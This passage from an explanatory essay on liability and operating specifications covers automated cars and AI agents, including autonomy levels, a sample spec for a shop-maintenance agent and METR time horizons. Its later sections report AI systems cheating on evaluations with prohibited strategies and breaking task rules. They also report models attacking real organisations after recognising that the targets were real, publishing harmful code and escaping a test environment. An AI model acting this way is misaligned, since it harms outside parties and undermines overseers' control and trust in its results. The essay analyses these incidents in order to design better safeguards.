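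The developer's liability also needs limits. A doctor goes beyond what the developer tested by using the software on a patient who has had laser treatment, because the trial excluded such patients. A clinic also does so if it tells a patient her eyes are healthy when the software rejected her photographs. The doctor or the clinic should be responsible for those decisions, provided the developer stated the conditions clearly.

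### What the law needs from the specification

Any rule that changes the liable party when the system starts driving needs a record of when control passed and why, because the moment of impact alone is a poor guide. In the Tempe crash, the safety driver took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, which switched off the automated system. A rule based only on who was driving at impact would have made the safety driver liable, even if she had been watching the road all evening and the car had swerved without warning.

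When an automated car hands control back to its driver, the specification has to define what counts as a completed transfer, and the car's recorder has to store the takeover request, the driver's response and the confirmation that the driver was ready. A court can then distinguish a driver who ignored a request for ten seconds from one who grabbed the wheel in a panic.

If liability depends on the operating conditions, someone also has to enforce those conditions. Uber's system could be switched on only on mapped routes, but the company relied on the safety driver to avoid heavy rain and snow. If a car had crashed in a snowstorm, Uber could have blamed the driver for using the system there. A court would have less reason to accept this excuse if the car could have detected the snow and kept the system from switching on. Manufacturers who want drivers to be liable outside the operating conditions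 should at least have the car enforce every limit it can measure.

A performance standard matters most where liability depends on fault. To decide whether a car drove badly, a court has to compare it with something, and legal scholars have debated using a "reasonable computer driver" modelled on the reasonable human one. The comparison would have been easy for the Tempe crash, since even a moderately attentive person would probably have done better. It would be much harder for the first impact in the Cruise collision, where the result depends on whether the court assumes a person's reaction time or a machine's.

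Britain's insurance rule lets the victim receive compensation before anyone settles which standard applies. The standard becomes important when the insurer tries to recover its money from the manufacturer. That dispute is between two companies, which can both afford to argue about reaction times.

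## Software agents given open-ended tasks

An insurer and a manufacturer may argue about a car's reaction time, but they agree that the car was supposed to avoid hitting people. An AI agent, which is software that uses an AI model to take actions such as editing files or filling in web forms, may be given its whole task in one sentence. For example, an employee might type "keep our online shop up to date and fix the bugs". This instruction specifies no operating domain or fallback. It also doesn't say to avoid testing fixes on customers' real accounts, though a programmer would know this without asking.

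### The user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, classify agents by the role that remains for the user. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's developers designed it to operate without the user's involvement. To show that this is a choice, they send the same request, for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy, to the same model with the same tools at five levels:

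| Level | User's role | Who does the work | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request | Controls everything |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan, and they divide the tasks | Edits the agent's work or takes it over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks for advice and preferences | Comments, pauses the agent or requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
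| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it meets an obstacle or needs consent for a consequential action | Answers the agent's requests |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything | Reads the activity log or uses an emergency off switch |

Like the driving levels, these levels describe who does what, but not how well they do it. A developer can make a very capable agent ask for approval before every action, or let a weak one work unsupervised on simple tasks.

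A Level 4 agent is most like a Level 3 car, because its user doesn't have to watch it but does have to respond when it asks. The agent's user usually has much longer to respond than the car's driver. An agent that needs a password can wait overnight without harming anyone, but one that stops halfway through reorganising a shop's customer database might leave the shop closed until the user answers.

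The schemes differ most at their highest level. A Level 5 car can drive anywhere, but a Level 5 agent might only run calculations. Feng and colleagues would say that this agent has high autonomy and low agency, since it has few tools. Their levels have no equivalent of the operational design domain, so they propose adding one through an "autonomy certificate". An outside body would certify the highest level at which an agent may work with a particular model, set of tools and environment. If the developer added a tool, it would need to renew the certificate.

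To find an agent's level, an examiner would first run it without help, then add more help in each round until it reached a required success rate. This test fits awkwardly with their definition of autonomy. An agent designed to ask permission would stall in the first round unless the examiner removed the need to ask, in which case it might pass and count as Level 5. The result also depends on the required rate. The same agent could be Level 5 if it has to succeed half the time and Level 2 if it has to succeed 95 percent of the time.

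Other scales use the same numbers and words differently. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), a Level 3 agent is fully autonomous in some conditions and decides when to return control to a person, a definition closer to the driving levels. On one scale in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the AI is the "consultant" at Level 2, while on Feng and colleagues' scale the user is the consultant at Level 3. A contract for a "Level 3 agent" therefore has to name the scale.

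*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five user roles to help companies sort their own agents by risk, with stricter controls at higher levels. This is sensible as long as companies don't judge risk by level alone. A Level 4 agent that can delete the customer database is more dangerous than a Level 5 agent that can only do arithmetic, especially if the approver no longer reads requests before approving them.

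### A performance description for the online shop

Before the shop's owner hands its maintenance to an agent, she could write a description like this one, with figures invented for the example:

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Job | Install updates to the shop's software, and fix reported bugs that a test can reproduce |
| Tools | Code editor, test system, list of reported bugs |
| Targets | A separate copy of the shop's code, and no other system |
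| Conditions | Changes of up to 300 lines, in code that automated tests cover |
| Success | At least 90% of proposed changes are correct, and at most 1% of released changes contain an error |
| Approval | Needed to release a change, alter a test, delete data, spend money or send anything outside the company |
| Stopping | After three failed attempts, on reaching an unlisted system, or after a day without a reply; the live shop stays as it was |
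| Checking | The engineer on duty reviews every change, and a colleague rechecks 20 a month |
| Responsibility | The head of engineering for the tools and targets, and the engineer on duty for what she approves |

The two success figures differ because people and tests catch some of the agent's errors. Suppose the agent proposes 200 changes a month and 180 are correct. The automated tests catch 15 of the 20 errors, and the engineer catches 4 of the remaining 5, so one of the 181 released changes contains an error, or about 0.6 percent. If she gets bored and approves everything, 5 of the 185 released changes contain errors, or 2.7 percent. The shop then fails its own requirement even though the agent's performance hasn't changed.

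Reviewing 185 changes a month at ten minutes each takes about 31 hours. If the agent requests approval only for important changes, it has to identify which ones are important, and Feng and colleagues warn that this may be hard to do reliably. A fixed list of actions that need approval avoids much of that problem, although the agent will sometimes stop for something harmless.

The owner can also enforce some of these limits instead of relying on the agent to follow them. An agent without access to customer records can't delete them, however it interprets its instructions. Uber, by contrast, relied on a safety driver to keep its test cars out of snow. Other entries, such as whether a change is correct, still need judgment.

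### What a time horizon measures

Capability scores look like an easier way to decide whether an agent is good enough. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes one of the best known, the time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50 percent horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which that chance is one half. It doesn't measure how long the agent can work alone.

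On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the developer Anthropic, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent success and 27 minutes at 80 percent. A curve of the kind METR uses that passes through both points is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / 289)^0.585),

where t is the task length in minutes. It gives these predictions:

| Time a person needs | Predicted chance of success |
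|---|---|
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 7 minutes | 90% |
| 7 seconds | 99% |

The shop requires a 90 percent success rate, which reduces the time horizon from the headline figure of nearly five hours to seven minutes. The last row is too far outside the measured range to rely on. METR doesn't report horizons at 99 percent because doing so would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would depend heavily on the choice of method.

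An average also does not show which tasks an agent fails. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, an OpenAI model, always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If a company could identify in advance the tasks at which the agent always succeeds, it could assign only those, and the agent's success rate would be far higher than the horizon suggests.

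METR's tasks are also more self-contained than most jobs, and a computer can usually score the results. The people who set the reference times know as little about the project as a new employee would, whereas a programmer who regularly works on it knows, for example, why someone wrote a strange piece of code six years ago. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. It added the warning in May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results.

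Even below 16 hours, increasing the horizon by the same factor may not represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes barely differ in how hard they are for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

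In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and described these capabilities as increasingly hard to measure. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage. In one task, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. The newest models came closer, reaching "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

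Companies' own records contain similar evidence. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes coding agents' performance in AI research as uneven. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI found that its models do worse on real tasks assigned by employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier and simpler to check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. Some of the gap between benchmarks and real work probably comes from stricter judging, since an employee can reject work that an automatic test would accept. But the shop's engineer will judge the agent's work in much the same way as those employees.

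A score doesn't show whether the agent stayed within its limits either. METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, but the result depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model had cheated, for example by using a prohibited strategy. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. The shop's description requires approval to alter a test because an agent that may edit both the code and the test can get a perfect result by weakening the test.

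Another benchmark suggests that the problem isn't confined to one model. In *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), the best system scored 12 percent on work from fields such as chip design, law and software engineering. *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, an article on the Turkish technology site Tamindir, reports that models broke at least one rule of the task in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials. The count is second-hand and doesn't distinguish serious breaches from trivial ones, but an owner who saw only the 12 percent score would not know that any rules had been broken.

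### Who had to check the targets

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes agents that went beyond their permitted targets, which no one noticed for months. The company tests its models' security skills by asking them to break into a machine on a simulated network and find hidden information. An outside company, Irregular, provided the test environment. Anthropic told the model that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but set no limits on where the model could look.

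The two companies had misunderstood each other, and the environment was connected to the internet. In six runs, models broke into real systems belonging to three organisations. Anthropic found these runs by reviewing 141,006 in total, a rate of about one in 23,500. The earliest incident was in April, and the review began on July 23.

Confirming that a target was in scope involved several duties: listing the machines that the model was allowed to attack, making sure it could reach no others, testing that isolation beforehand, and watching the logs during the run. Irregular built the environment, so it was well placed to isolate it. Anthropic decided to run its models there and wrote their instructions, so it was responsible for the list and for making sure that somebody had tested the isolation. In its account, Anthropic doesn't state which company had agreed to do that test. Neither company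 knew about the connection, and Anthropic acknowledges that both could have reviewed their records more thoroughly.

The model could hardly have had the first duty. It had no list to compare a target with, and its instructions were wrong about the one fact that mattered most. By the HAVEit researchers' ordering, it lacked the ability that responsibility requires. But a designer can still require a model to stop when it finds evidence that a target is real, and the three models differed on this:

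- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, and didn't stop. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 noted that its planned action would be unacceptable on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation.
- An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, though only after breaking in.

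Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model's behaviour doesn't match what its developers intend. This is fair for the research model but generous for Opus 4.7, which continued after the misunderstanding had cleared up. Anthropic also has an interest in the milder interpretation, and it was discussing an independent review with METR. It cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison of the models.

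Anthropic thinks the models probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if their instructions had clearly stated which systems were in scope. The details suggest that such a statement would need to identify machines, and to limit actions as well as targets. In the Opus 4.7 runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real website, so a list of company names would have seemed to permit the attack. In the Mythos 5 run, the model published harmful code where outsiders could download it, and the harm reached a security company that the model had never selected as a target. Preventing that takes a limit on actions, like the shop's rule about sending things outside the company.

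Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". With this, it accepted role responsibility for the repairs, but the statement does not settle how a court would divide liability between the two companies. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, lists a temporary halt in training, stronger security procedures and organisational changes among the consequences.

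In a related case, a clear scope and a correct connection would not have been enough. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which commits the company to tracking, investigating and disclosing cases of concerning behaviour, along with six reports. Such reports can help other developers find gaps in their own limits, but they come after the event, so someone also has to watch the agent while it runs and be able to stop it.

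In *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, the law firm Lowenstein cautions that two disclosures in nine days show the risk is real but don't establish an industry pattern. Both concerned tests of hacking ability, in which the developer had told the model to attack something. An agent that updates an online shop has no such instruction, but it can still take a broad goal too far. In Chan's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, a specialist named Gan warns that an agent left to choose its own methods may meet its objective in ways that nobody intended. The shop's head of engineering would therefore have to turn "no other system" into a list of machines the agent may reach, and have someone test whether the agent's account can reach an unlisted one before the agent starts work.
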